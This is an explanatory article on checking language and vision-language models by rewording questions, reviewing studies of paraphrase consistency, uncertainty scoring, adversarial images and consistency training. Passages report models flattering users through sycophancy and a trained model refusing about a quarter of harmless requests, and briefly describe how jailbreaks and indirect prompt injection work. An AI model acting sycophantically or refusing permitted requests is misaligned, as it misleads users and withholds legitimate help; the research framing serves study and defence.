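# Consistency across reworded questions as a test of AI reliability and a defence against manipulated inputs

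## What does it mean to check a model by asking the same question in different ways?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. A vision-language model replies to an image and text together. Both can be wrong in fluent, confident prose, so the wording of a single answer is a poor guide to whether it is right. A tester can learn more by asking the same question in several wordings and comparing the replies, which requires neither the correct answer nor access to the model's internals. Researchers use such comparisons to find unreliable answers and to protect models from people who tamper with the prompt or the image.

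*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026), which describes a defence for vision-language models, gives the example of asking whether the jeans or the T-shirt is more prominent in a picture. It lists five other versions of the question, which replace the two options with lower body wear and upper body wear, pants and shirt, leg area and chest area, denim pants and cotton shirt, or clothing for legs and clothing for torso. Suppose a model picks the upper-body option in four of these but the lower-body option in the "leg area" version. What could the odd answer mean?

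### Four explanations for one odd answer

Perhaps the model lacks the knowledge to settle the question. It may rate the two garments as about equally prominent, so that a small change of wording changes its answer. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) uses the standard term for this lack of knowledge, epistemic uncertainty, under which the model's output spreads more evenly over the possible answers.

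A model's answers may also vary because the question has more than one good answer. "Prominent", for example, can mean larger, brighter or nearer the centre. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) takes the question "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" from an existing question set. Both "dyslexia" and "anagram" are valid answers, so a model that switches between them may not be missing any knowledge. Uncertainty that comes from the question rather than the model is called aleatoric uncertainty.

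People often disagree for this reason. In *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019) asked crowd workers why ten people had not all given the same answer to each of 44,955 questions about images. Ambiguity was a reason in 81.3% of cases, while careless or junk answers, the human counterpart of a malfunction, were a reason in about 1.1%. These proportions may not carry over to models, but they are grounds for not treating every odd answer as a fault. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) argues that ambiguity also depends partly on the model, so one that knows only one of several valid answers may answer consistently even when the question is unclear.

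A third possibility is that the rewording changed the question. If the jeans in the picture are hanging over a chair, they are not in anybody's "leg area", so the odd answer is a correct reply to a different question. Sometimes the change in meaning is obvious. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) gives its human checkers the example of a sentence about a committee voting to approve a budget, which is reworded naturally but now says the committee voted to reject it. The change can also be slight, and *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that paraphrases are often similar in meaning but not identical.

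Careful studies therefore screen their rewordings. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) discards near-copies of the original, then uses two automatic checks to confirm that each remaining version asks for exactly the same thing. On about 1,250 pairs, human annotators agreed with the screening results 92–98% of the time. For *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2019), people wrote 121,512 rewordings of questions about images, and a second group of people rejected 1,320 of them. Screening reduces the problem but probably leaves a few bad rewordings in every hundred, and any disagreement they cause comes from the test rather than the model.

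The last explanation is tampering. In the case Xu and colleagues report, an attacker altered the image's pixels so that the model chose "jeans" instead of the right answer, "t shirt". Such an alteration may work on some wordings of the question and fail on others.

The four-to-one split looks the same in all four cases.

### Ways of varying a question

Rewording is one of several ways to get more than one answer out of a model.

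| Method | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase (rewording) | Words and sentence structure | The meaning, and so the correct answer |
| Resampling | The model's random choices as it writes | Every character of the prompt |
| Decomposition | The question itself, which gives way to several smaller ones | The matter that the smaller questions settle together |
| Character-level alteration | Letters and symbols | The intended words, as far as a reader can still make them out |

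Resampling works because a model normally picks each next word at random, with likelier words picked more often, so the same prompt can yield different answers. A majority vote returns the answer that most versions produced, and is usually called self-consistency when the answers are resampled from one unchanged prompt. Resampling can miss inconsistencies that rewording reveals. A model might give one answer ten times out of ten to the first wording and a different answer ten times out of ten to the second, and resampling either prompt alone would show no inconsistency. To isolate the effect of wording, Faghih and colleagues remove the randomness (deterministic decoding), so that any change in the answer comes from the change in the prompt.

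Decomposition goes further from the original question by splitting it into smaller ones. For "Is this rice noodle soup?", Xu and colleagues ask whether thin strands are visible, whether the noodles look translucent or opaque, what colour they are and whether there is broth. A rule then combines the answers, for example that thin, translucent noodles in broth probably mean rice noodle soup. The rule can introduce errors. Glass noodles are also translucent, so the conclusion could be false even if every smaller answer is right.

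Character-level alteration is the crudest of the four. A typical case is to swap two neighbouring letters, so that "thanks" becomes "thakns".

The full version of PDA combines methods. It makes five paraphrases, splits each into three smaller questions, uses the three replies to form one answer per paraphrase, and takes a majority vote over the five answers. The jeans-and-shirt versions above come from a lighter variant and are not strictly paraphrases. Xu and colleagues call them logically equivalent, meaning that they are intended to keep the same option correct even if the question's meaning changes.

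### Consistency, accuracy and robustness

Consistency is how much a model's answers agree when the same question is worded differently, even if they are wrong, while accuracy is whether they are right. Four invented sets of answers show the difference. Each set contains answers to five wordings of a question about the country where Marie Curie was born, which was Poland.

| | Majority right | Majority wrong |
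|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | Poland, Poland, Poland, Poland, Poland | France, France, France, France, France |
| **Inconsistent** | Poland, Poland, Poland, France, France | France, France, France, Poland, Poland |

The case in the top right-hand cell is a problem because comparing the model's answers cannot reveal it. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021) describe a clear example in *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*. A small model trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same had learned to label every pair "equivalent". It was therefore 100% consistent, but its accuracy was 68.4%, the share of test pairs that were in fact equivalent.

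When a question has a single right answer, a model that answers every version correctly is also consistent, but a model can be consistent and wrong every time. Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024), in *MM-R3*, accordingly describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a vision-language model. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) tests whether a model's answers to the "true" and "false" versions of a claim fit together, and similarly cautions that the discrepancy between them does not rank models by factual performance.

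To measure consistency, testers must decide when two answers count as the same. Chou and colleagues asked a model one question about a horse in three different wordings and got three replies: to protect "them" from splinters, to protect the horse's legs, and to make the hooves more visible. The third plainly differs from the other two, but it is less clear whether the first two differ from each other. Their test scores each pair of answers for similarity and counts a pair as consistent if it scores above 0.7. With a higher threshold, more pairs could count as inconsistent even though the replies were the same.

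Some measures deliberately combine consistency with correctness. Shah and colleagues' consensus score is the share of all groups of *k* versions of a question in which the model answers every version correctly. The score depends heavily on *k*. If a model gets three of four versions right, it scores 3/4 when *k* is 1, 3/6 when *k* is 2, 1/4 when *k* is 3 and 0 when *k* is 4.

Adversarial robustness, a third property, is whether a model keeps giving the right answer when someone alters the input to make it fail. The rewordings of Faghih and colleagues are not adversarial, because nobody chose them to make the model fail. A model can answer consistently across such rewordings and still be vulnerable to an attack. For example, if an attacker alters the jeans picture strongly enough, the model may wrongly answer "jeans" to all five wordings.

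### Inputs that somebody has altered on purpose

An adversarial input is a prompt or image that someone has altered to make a model answer wrongly or break its rules. Four kinds are relevant below.

The classic attack on images makes small changes to pixels. A digital image stores each colour value as a number from 0 to 255, and a budget of 2/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most two. A person sees no difference, but the attacker can choose the direction of every change, and an image usually has more than a hundred thousand values.

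A jailbreak is any prompt that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks use a machine-optimised suffix, a string of text that a search program has tuned, symbol by symbol, to push the model towards such content when added to the end of a request. The suffix often looks like gibberish. A fluent jailbreak uses ordinary prose instead, for instance by wrapping the request in a story. Paraphrasing a prompt will probably destroy a gibberish suffix but can leave the persuasive content of a story intact.

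Prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads while doing a task, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from what the user wanted. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official US classification of attacks, uses the term more broadly. According to an OECD summary, it distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection, and these hidden instructions are the indirect kind.

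Any of these can also be an adaptive attack, one whose designer knows what defence is in place and plans around it.

### Detection and aggregation

A system can handle disagreement among the answers in two ways. In detection, it flags the disagreement as a warning, and either a person reviews the case or the model declines to answer. (Letting a model decline questions on which it looks unreliable is called selective prediction.) In aggregation, the system combines the answers, usually by majority vote, and returns one. With the four-to-one split, a detector that requires unanimity withholds the answer, while a majority vote returns "T-shirt".

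Taking a majority vote across reworded questions helps only if the most common answer is right. Disagreement among the answers can help detect errors even when the majority is wrong, provided that wrong answers come with more disagreement than right ones. Neither method helps when the model gives the same wrong answer to every version of the question.

Software engineers used this kind of check long before today's chatbots. When they do not know a program's correct output, they change the input in a way that should not matter and see whether the output changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to language processing as the invariance test. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should not change whether the tweet is classified as positive or negative, yet swaps of this kind changed the classification by Google's commercial service in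 20.8% of cases. The test is attractive because nobody has to label the tweets first. However, the change has to suit the task. Jang and colleagues observe that replacing London with Seoul in a question about population makes it a different question.

The same idea has been used to detect images manipulated to fool a network. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018) made 1,000 copies of each of 500 pictures of handwritten digits, with small random changes to each copy, and counted how often the network's label changed. For pictures that the network labelled correctly, the label changed in 0.13% of copies. For attacked pictures, it changed in 4.86% to 10.41%, depending on the attack. Their method flags a picture as attacked when this rate passes a threshold.

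A companion study, *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2018), alters the network instead of the picture and suggests why this works. Attackers look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, so their pictures tend to land just across the boundary between two labels, where a small random change easily moves them back.

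Ordinary mistakes are also unstable. In the digit experiment, pictures that the network misread without an attack changed label in 3.68% of copies, a rate far closer to that of attacked pictures than to that of correctly read ones. In the companion study, which used small colour photographs, ordinary mistakes changed label in 17.95% of altered networks at the lightest setting, more often than pictures from two of the five attacks (10.36% and 14.06%). Both studies define an "adversarial" input as any input that the network gets wrong. Their results are good evidence that instability signals an unreliable answer, but much weaker evidence that it can be used to tell an attack from an ordinary error.

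The best-known precursor of aggregation is randomised smoothing. Smoothing means running a model on many altered copies of an input and returning the result that most copies produce. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) make many copies of an image, add random noise to each, have a classifier label them, and return the most common label. The noise is much larger than the tampering and can "drown out" the attacker's small changes.

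They also prove a guarantee. If the winning label has probability *p_A* under the noise, the runner-up has *p_B*, and the noise has strength *σ*, then no alteration shorter than

*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p_A*) − Φ⁻¹(*p_B*))

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, and length here is the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. With *σ* = 0.5 and a 90-to-10 split, *R* is about 0.64.

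The guarantee covers only small changes well. An attacker who changes every colour value of a 224-by-224 image by the full 2/255 allowed moves the image a distance of about 3. At that radius Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct label for 12% of test images, compared with 49% at a radius of 0.5. The theorem also requires random noise with a known distribution and a measure of distance between images. Rewordings of a question have neither, so a vote over them follows the same procedure as randomised smoothing but is not covered by its proof.

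### Reading the results

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim. If an attacker sends 200 jailbreak prompts and the model complies with 30, the rate is 15%. Image studies often report accuracy under attack instead, and the two need not add up to 100%. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 images correctly, and an attack on those 80 leaves only 20 correct. Accuracy under attack is 20 out of 100, or 20%, while the attack success rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%.

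The usual measure for detection is AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. For example, the score might be the number of wordings, out of five, that produce the same answer. If two correct answers score 5 and 3 and two wrong ones score 4 and 2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four correct-wrong pairs (5 over 4, 5 over 2, 3 over 2), so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5, and scores that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one would give 1.

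The same measure works for any two groups, and Staliūnaitė and colleagues use it to test whether a model's uncertainty can distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on a question set with many ambiguous items. Scores based on resampled answers reached only about 0.54, so how much the answers vary is almost no help in telling whether a question is ambiguous. Scores based on readings from inside the model reached 0.71 and 0.73.

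## How often do models change their answer when a question is reworded?

Rewording questions can change many of a model's individual answers while leaving its overall score almost the same. Faghih and colleagues measured both effects in 13 language models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Average accuracy changed by five percentage points or less in most cases, but for the least stable models, up to 47% of questions had conflicting results across different wordings.

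The questions come from four public test sets. SimpleQA contains difficult questions with short factual answers, of which GPT-4.1 gets only 38% right. TruthfulQA contains questions that can lead a model to repeat popular falsehoods. GSM8K consists of school maths word problems, and MATH-500 consists of harder maths problems.

GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4.1, wrote the rewordings. The researchers told it to change the structure, for example by reordering clauses, or the tone, for example by making it formal or casual. They dropped any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini first checked that the meaning was unchanged, and a second model checked that the original and the rewording each implied the other. The second check has to run both ways because a version that drops a condition can follow from the original without being equivalent to it.

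For the factual questions, four models graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a grade was kept only if at least three agreed. For the mathematics questions, equal values such as 0.25 and 1/4 counted as the same answer.

### What counts as a change

In this invented example, a model answers four questions, each in its original wording and in four rewordings. R means right and W means wrong.

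| Question | Original | Four rewordings | Majority of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | R | R, R, R, R | R |
| B | R | W, W, W, R | W |
| C | W | R, R, R, W | R |
| D | W | W, W, W, W | W |

The model's accuracy is 50% on the original wordings, 50% by majority answer and 50% across all 20 answers. Anyone who looked only at average accuracy would conclude that rewording had no effect.

The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the answer to the original wording gets a different grade from the majority. Here that happens on B and C, so the rate is 50%. A set of answers conflicts if its grades are not all the same, which is also true of B and C. Conflict is easier to trigger because one odd reply to a rewording causes a conflict but not a mismatch.

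Two further measures give the upper and lower ends of a range. The model answers at least one wording correctly for A, B and C (75%), but answers every wording correctly only for A (25%). Like the consensus score, both figures depend on how many wordings the tester uses. Faghih and colleagues treat the first figure as an estimate of what the model knows, arguing that a lucky guess is unlikely when the model must write out the answer. This argument is convincing when the answer is a name or a date, but less so when only two or three answers are plausible.

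### How gains and losses cancel out

GPT-4.1's results on 1,040 SimpleQA questions show the same pattern as the invented example. Its accuracy was 38.3% on the original wordings and 38.4% when the majority answer was used instead, a difference of one question. But about 45 answers changed from correct to not correct, and about 46 changed the other way. Around 55 more moved between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which doesn't affect accuracy. Together, these changes gave a mismatch rate of 13.9%.

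The highest mismatch rates were just over 23%. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model, had one of these rates on TruthfulQA, where its accuracy was 16.9% both before and after the questions were reworded.

Public test questions often end up in models' training text, so a model might have memorised the published wording. If so, rewording should mostly turn correct answers into wrong ones. Faghih and colleagues point out that it also often turns wrong answers into correct ones, so memorisation cannot fully explain the changed answers.

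In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), rewording school science questions made two small models lose more correct answers than they gained, which lowered their accuracy by 6 to 10 points.

### Strong and weak models, facts and mathematics

The table gives the share of questions with conflicting grades for three of the models that Faghih and colleagues tested. "8B" means eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

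| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29.7% | 21.0% | 15.1% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 32.9% | 36.4% | 34.0% | 24.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 5.0% | 33.3% | 22.1% | 18.1% |

Stronger models are generally more stable, but Qwen-2.5 7B seems the steadiest of the three on SimpleQA because it declines to answer about 97% of the questions, however they are worded. Llama-3.1 8B, which declines about 96%, looks equally steady.

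Even GPT-4.1 does not answer reliably when questions are reworded. On TruthfulQA, it answers 76.3% of questions correctly in their original wording and 85.7% in at least one wording, but only 58.5% in every wording. So when it gets the original question right, it gets at least one rewording wrong nearly a quarter of the time. For Llama-3 8B, the figures are 28.8%, 51.0% and 13.1%, so this happens more than half the time. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the much stronger models released since may do better.

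When questions are reworded, GPT-4.1 changes its answers to factual questions more often than its answers to mathematical ones, but its average accuracy falls further on the mathematical ones, by 4.3 points on GSM8K compared with 0.9 on SimpleQA. GPT-4.1 gets 94% of the GSM8K problems right before rewording, so it has too few wrong answers to correct to make up for the right answers it loses.

The mathematical figures also understate the instability, because they are based only on whether each answer is right. When Llama-3 8B answers two randomly chosen wordings of a GSM8K problem, there is a 17% chance that one answer is right and the other wrong, but a 29% chance that the two answers differ, because the model often gives two different wrong numbers.

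### Opinions and exam instructions

Rewording also affects models' answers to opinion questions. *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) tested five models on 200 opinion questions, with five rewordings of each, and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither" as answers. For the three most consistent models (DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), about 90% of answers matched the majority answer for their question.

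Even a model that says "Yes" to nine questions in ten, regardless of content, would match itself on 82% of pairs by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (*p_o* − *p_e*)/(1 − *p_e*), where *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The three most consistent models scored between 0.64 and 0.67. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, which had seemed only somewhat less consistent before the correction, scored about 0.31.

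Opinion studies that report only averages can also miss changes that cancel out. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examines what models choose to protect, such as a watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat when rain is falling on both. It finds no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices across 262 reworded prompts. It compares overall rates, however, so individual choices could still have changed in opposite directions.

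Some researchers keep the question the same and reword the instructions around it. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) gave nine open models the same exam questions under ten different instructions. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, accuracy varied by 1.3 to 15.2 points depending on the model, even after the researchers excluded one instruction that sharply lowered every model's score. Only some of the instructions asked for step-by-step reasoning, so part of the spread probably comes from the extra reasoning.

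More accurate models were not always more consistent. Llama-3.1 70B was 6.6 points more accurate on MMLU-Pro than Llama-3 70B, but its answers matched across 70.8% of pairs of instructions, compared with 72% for the older model.

Nalbandyan and colleagues also resampled answers to a fixed prompt, which shows how much answers vary without any rewording. Llama-3.1 405B, the largest model they tested, gave matching answers in 83.3% of pairs. Answers were identical across all five runs 85% of the time for the easiest mathematics problems, but only 29.6% of the time for the hardest.

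Percentages from these studies are not directly comparable because they measure consistency differently. If four of five answers agree and one differs, the opinion measure is 80%, the share of answers that match the majority. The exam measure is 60%, because only six of the ten pairs of answers match. Faghih and colleagues would count the whole set as conflicting.

### Questions about images

Vision-language models have the same weakness. In an early test, Chou and colleagues found that two models, BLIP-2 and LLaVA, always gave the same answer to a repeated question when randomness was switched off, but were much less consistent when the question was reworded.

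Models change their answers less often when the question is simple. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), three open models named an object's colour in response to eight wordings, such as "What color is this?" and "Identify the color". On average, all eight answers agreed for 81.7% of images. Taken alone, each rewording produced the same answer as the original question 93.9% of the time. If the disagreements were spread randomly across images, all eight answers would have agreed for only about 64% of them, so the disagreements must cluster on certain images that are hard for the models.

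Medical images have received the most attention, because a diagnosis should not depend on a doctor's phrasing. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) describes a test of four systems that read microscope slides of tissue. Rewording had no detectable effect on their accuracy but changed their answers to between 8% and 23% of questions, much as in the text studies.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, made 92,856 rewordings of questions about chest X-rays and tested nine models. Rewording reversed a model's yes-or-no answer between 3% and 37% of the time, depending on the model. Two general-purpose models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, reversed their answers 19.3% and 22.8% of the time on X-rays from a Boston hospital. The paper tested these two only on the 500 questions that had caused the most reversals across models, so their rates overstate how often they would change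 an answer in ordinary use.

How often answers changed depended on the type of rewording. Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", reversed 6–8% of answers. Changing how the question framed the finding, such as from "Is there X?" to "Can X be identified?", reversed 25–35%.

A model can answer reworded questions about an X-ray consistently while relying little on the image. When Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced each X-ray with a plain grey image, MedGemma-27B gave the same answer as before to 85.0% of questions about whether a finding was present, compared with 66.4% for the smaller MedGemma-4B. MedGemma-27B also changed its answer about half as often when these questions were reworded (9.4% against 18.2%), perhaps partly because it relied less on the image. However, models that rely less on the image don't always change their answers less often. CheXagent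 relied on it less than MedGemma-4B did and still had the highest reversal rate, 28.1%.

### How much of the instability comes from the test?

A tester can cause a recorded answer to change by failing to recognise a correct answer when scoring, or by changing the question's meaning when rewording it.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) make the first objection in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They gave seven models the same questions under 12 different sets of instructions and compared two ways of scoring. Rigid scoring either looks for an answer in an expected form or compares the probabilities a model assigns to the options, without letting it write a reply. In the alternative, another model judges whether the reply means the same as the correct answer.

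On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across different instructions under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model scored the answers, the standard deviation was half a point. Rankings of four open models also became more consistent across instructions, with the correlation between rankings rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

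This objection seriously undermines studies that varied the instructions and scored rigidly. Hua and colleagues name work by Voronov and colleagues (2024) and Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) as examples. The objection applies less to Nalbandyan and colleagues, who let the models write full replies and, for mathematics, used software that recognises equivalent expressions. Hua and colleagues found that method about as steady as a judge model. The objection hardly applies to Faghih and colleagues, who used four judges.

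The results of some image studies may be distorted. Sadanandan and Behzadan sorted replies into "yes" and "no" mainly by searching for keywords. They report that GPT-5-mini was 5.6% accurate on one set of yes-or-no questions, where guessing should give about 50%. Either the scoring or the selection of hard questions probably distorted that result.

Individual answers still change even with better scoring. For 50 questions from each of six test sets, Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers given under all 12 instructions. The grade was the same every time for 73% of questions, which they take as evidence of stability, but the other 27% were answered correctly under some instructions and incorrectly under others.

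Both studies tested GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA. In one, human graders found that correctness varied for 12% of questions. Faghih and colleagues, who reworded the question itself, found that it varied for 14.1%. The 12% figure comes from only six of 50 questions, so the closeness may be partly luck, but nothing here suggests that the effect is just an artifact of automatic grading.

The second objection, that the rewording changed the meaning, is harder to dismiss for opinion questions. In one example from Alhetelah and Ahmad, the original question asks whether higher education should be "provided at no cost to students", and one rewording asks whether it would be fair to make university "accessible without financial burden". Someone who favours generous loans could reasonably answer "No" to the first and "Yes" to the second. A single author checked all 1,000 rewordings. The X-ray questions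 raise a similar doubt, because a finding can be present without being identifiable in the image.

Faghih and colleagues tested for drift directly by repeating their GSM8K analysis with a stricter filter, which kept a rewording only if GPT-5 also accepted it. This made almost no difference for weak models such as Llama-3 8B, whose mismatch rate went from 13.7% to 13.1%. It made more difference for strong models, with GPT-4.1's rate falling from 3.1% to 2.0% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%. The researchers conclude that their findings hold, which is fair for the overall pattern, but between a third and a half of these two strong models' mismatches disappeared along with the doubtful rewordings. When a model makes few mistakes of its own, flaws in the test account for a larger share of its mismatches.

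### Larger models and longer reasoning

Within a family of models, the larger ones are usually more consistent. As the Qwen-3 models grow from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, their mismatch rate on GSM8K falls from 17.7% to 4.1%, although the 14-billion version has a slightly lower rate of 3.3%. Size is a poor guide to consistency across families. Nalbandyan and colleagues found that Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, was exactly as consistent on MMLU-Pro as Llama-3.1 with 70 billion.

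Many models can also reason at length in writing before they answer. Faghih and colleagues tested each Qwen-3 model with and without this reasoning. For the largest model, reasoning lowered the mismatch rate from 13.7% to 9.5% on TruthfulQA and from 4.1% to 3.1% on GSM8K, but raised it from 15.0% to 20.5% on SimpleQA. Four of the six model sizes became less stable on SimpleQA. This is probably because reasoning helps a model work out an answer but cannot supply a fact it never learned, such as a date, and more reasoning gives the model more ways to arrive at a different guess.

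### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can also train for consistency directly. This can make a model more accurate or only make its errors harder to detect, depending on which answers it is trained to match.

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained three small models to restate a multiple-choice question, reword it, and check that they would pick the same option for both versions. On general knowledge, all three became both more consistent and more accurate. On mathematics the results split:

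| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8% | 68.5% | 1.92 | 2.32 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.4% | 40.5% | 2.73 | 2.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.49 | 4.86 |

The consistency score is −log₂ of the average standard deviation of a model's accuracy across three wordings of a question, so each extra point means half as much variation. After training, Llama was more consistent but less accurate. Mistral's accuracy improved, though its consistency fell slightly. Before training, Mistral had less than half of Llama's accuracy but a higher consistency score, because it often got all three wordings wrong.

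Llama's improvement may look larger than it is. Choi chose the test questions because Llama gave unstable answers to them, so almost any change to the model would probably make it look steadier on that set. This problem affects the other two models less.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind instead used the model's own answer to a cleaner version of the prompt as the target. They wanted models to ignore text that should not affect the answer, and were not concerned with rewording. One example of such text is a user's remark that they prefer a wrong option, which can lead a model to agree out of sycophancy, the habit of endorsing whatever the user believes. Another is the story or role-play that a jailbreak wraps around a harmful request.

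In the main method, the model answers the plain prompt and is then trained to give the same answer when the extra text is added. This reduced sycophancy without lowering scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and two of the models scored slightly higher. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate of jailbreaks on one test set fell from 67.8% to 2.9%.

The training made Gemini safer but also less likely to answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It answered only about 75% of a set of them. With a second method, which trains the model to have matching internal activity on the two prompts, it answered 88%, but far more jailbreaks succeeded, an average of 38.1% over two test sets compared with 5.7% under the first method.

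The training also depends on the model giving a good answer to the plain prompt. For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only cases in which the model had refused the plain request, and they warn that without this filter the model could become consistently unsafe. Similarly, a model that wrongly answers "France" to a plain question would learn to answer "France" however a user phrased it.

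Rewording a question could dramatically change the answer given by MedGemma-4B, the model that Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tried to make more consistent in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. When asked "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs) about one X-ray, the model favoured "Yes" by odds of more than 6,000 to 1. When asked "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same X-ray, it slightly favoured "No".

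They first trained the model to minimise only the difference between its answers to two wordings. If *p* and *p′* are the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No" under each wording, the quantity to minimise was

½ [KL(*p* ‖ *p′*) + KL(*p′* ‖ *p*)]

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. This is zero whenever *p* and *p′* are identical, whether or not the answer is right. The model found the easiest way to get there. It answered "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance.

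Adding a second term that penalised wrong answers prevented the collapse. On 158 questions, the number of answers that changed with the wording fell from 23 (14.6%) to 7 (4.4%). Wrong answers rose from 25 to 28, lowering accuracy from 84.2% to 82.3%, a drop that could be due to chance. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital, accuracy rose by three points as the changes became rarer, so consistency and accuracy can improve together. On the first set, though, a doctor who reworded questions to catch the model's mistakes would have seen far fewer changed answers, even though the model made slightly more mistakes.

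## Does disagreement between rewordings show that an answer is wrong?

When a model gives differing answers to a question, its final answer is much more likely to be wrong. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) put each of 130 prompts five times to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and took each model's majority answer. The majority was wrong in 61 of the 99 cases where at least one answer differed (61.6%), and in 40 of the 421 cases where all five agreed (9.5%). Checking for disagreement would therefore have missed 40 of the 101 wrong answers.

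Arana and colleagues resampled a fixed prompt. Studies that compare this method with rewording the prompt give conflicting results on whether rewording catches more errors.

### Turning a set of answers into a score

To get a confidence score, a tester writes several versions of a question, collects an answer to each, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and measures how concentrated the answers are in one group.

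Suppose a model gives these answers to five wordings of "Which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics?": "St. Louis", "Saint Louis", "The host was St. Louis", "Chicago" and "London". They form groups of three, one and one. The simplest score is the largest group's share, which is 3/5, or 0.6. Another is the share of pairs that match, here three of ten, or 0.3. A third is the entropy of the groups,

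*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is each group's share of the answers. In this case *H* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95. Entropy is 0 when all the answers agree and rises as they spread out.

| How five answers divide | Largest share | Matching pairs | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 | 6 of 10 | 0.50 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.6 | 3 of 10 | 0.95 |
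| 1–1–1–1–1 | 0.2 | 0 of 10 | 1.61 |

Some testers instead count how many later answers match the first one. If the first answer had been "Chicago", this score would be zero, even though three of the other four answers agreed. This scoring method makes sense if the system returns its first answer, but not if it returns the majority answer.

How the answers are grouped can greatly change the score. A program that compared the five answers letter by letter would find five different answers and report the maximum entropy, 1.61. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers by meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and a 2024 *Nature* article by Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect false answers. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual rule that two answers belong in the same group only if each implies the other. "St. Louis" implies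 "a city in Missouri", but not the other way round, so those two answers would stay in separate groups.

Automatic judgements of sameness are imperfect, especially for longer replies. In *Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), 2,976 people rated how similar pairs of resampled replies were, and the researchers compared these ratings with several automatic measures, including semantic entropy. The best existing measure of how well one reply fits with the rest correlated at 0.80 with the human ratings. Agreement was worse on prompts from real chatbot users than on questions about a short story. For Llama's replies, for example, the correlations for individual pairs were 0.60 to 0.70 on the real prompts and 0.84 to 0.91 on the story questions. The study did not test whether consistent replies were correct, but its results suggest that a disagreement score for open-ended replies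 includes a fair amount of measurement error.

When the answer is a number or a letter, exact matching is enough. On tasks with such answers, Arana and colleagues found that their plain entropy score performed about as well as semantic entropy. This was expected because their version of semantic entropy also used exact matching on these tasks. Answers in full sentences may still need to be grouped by meaning.

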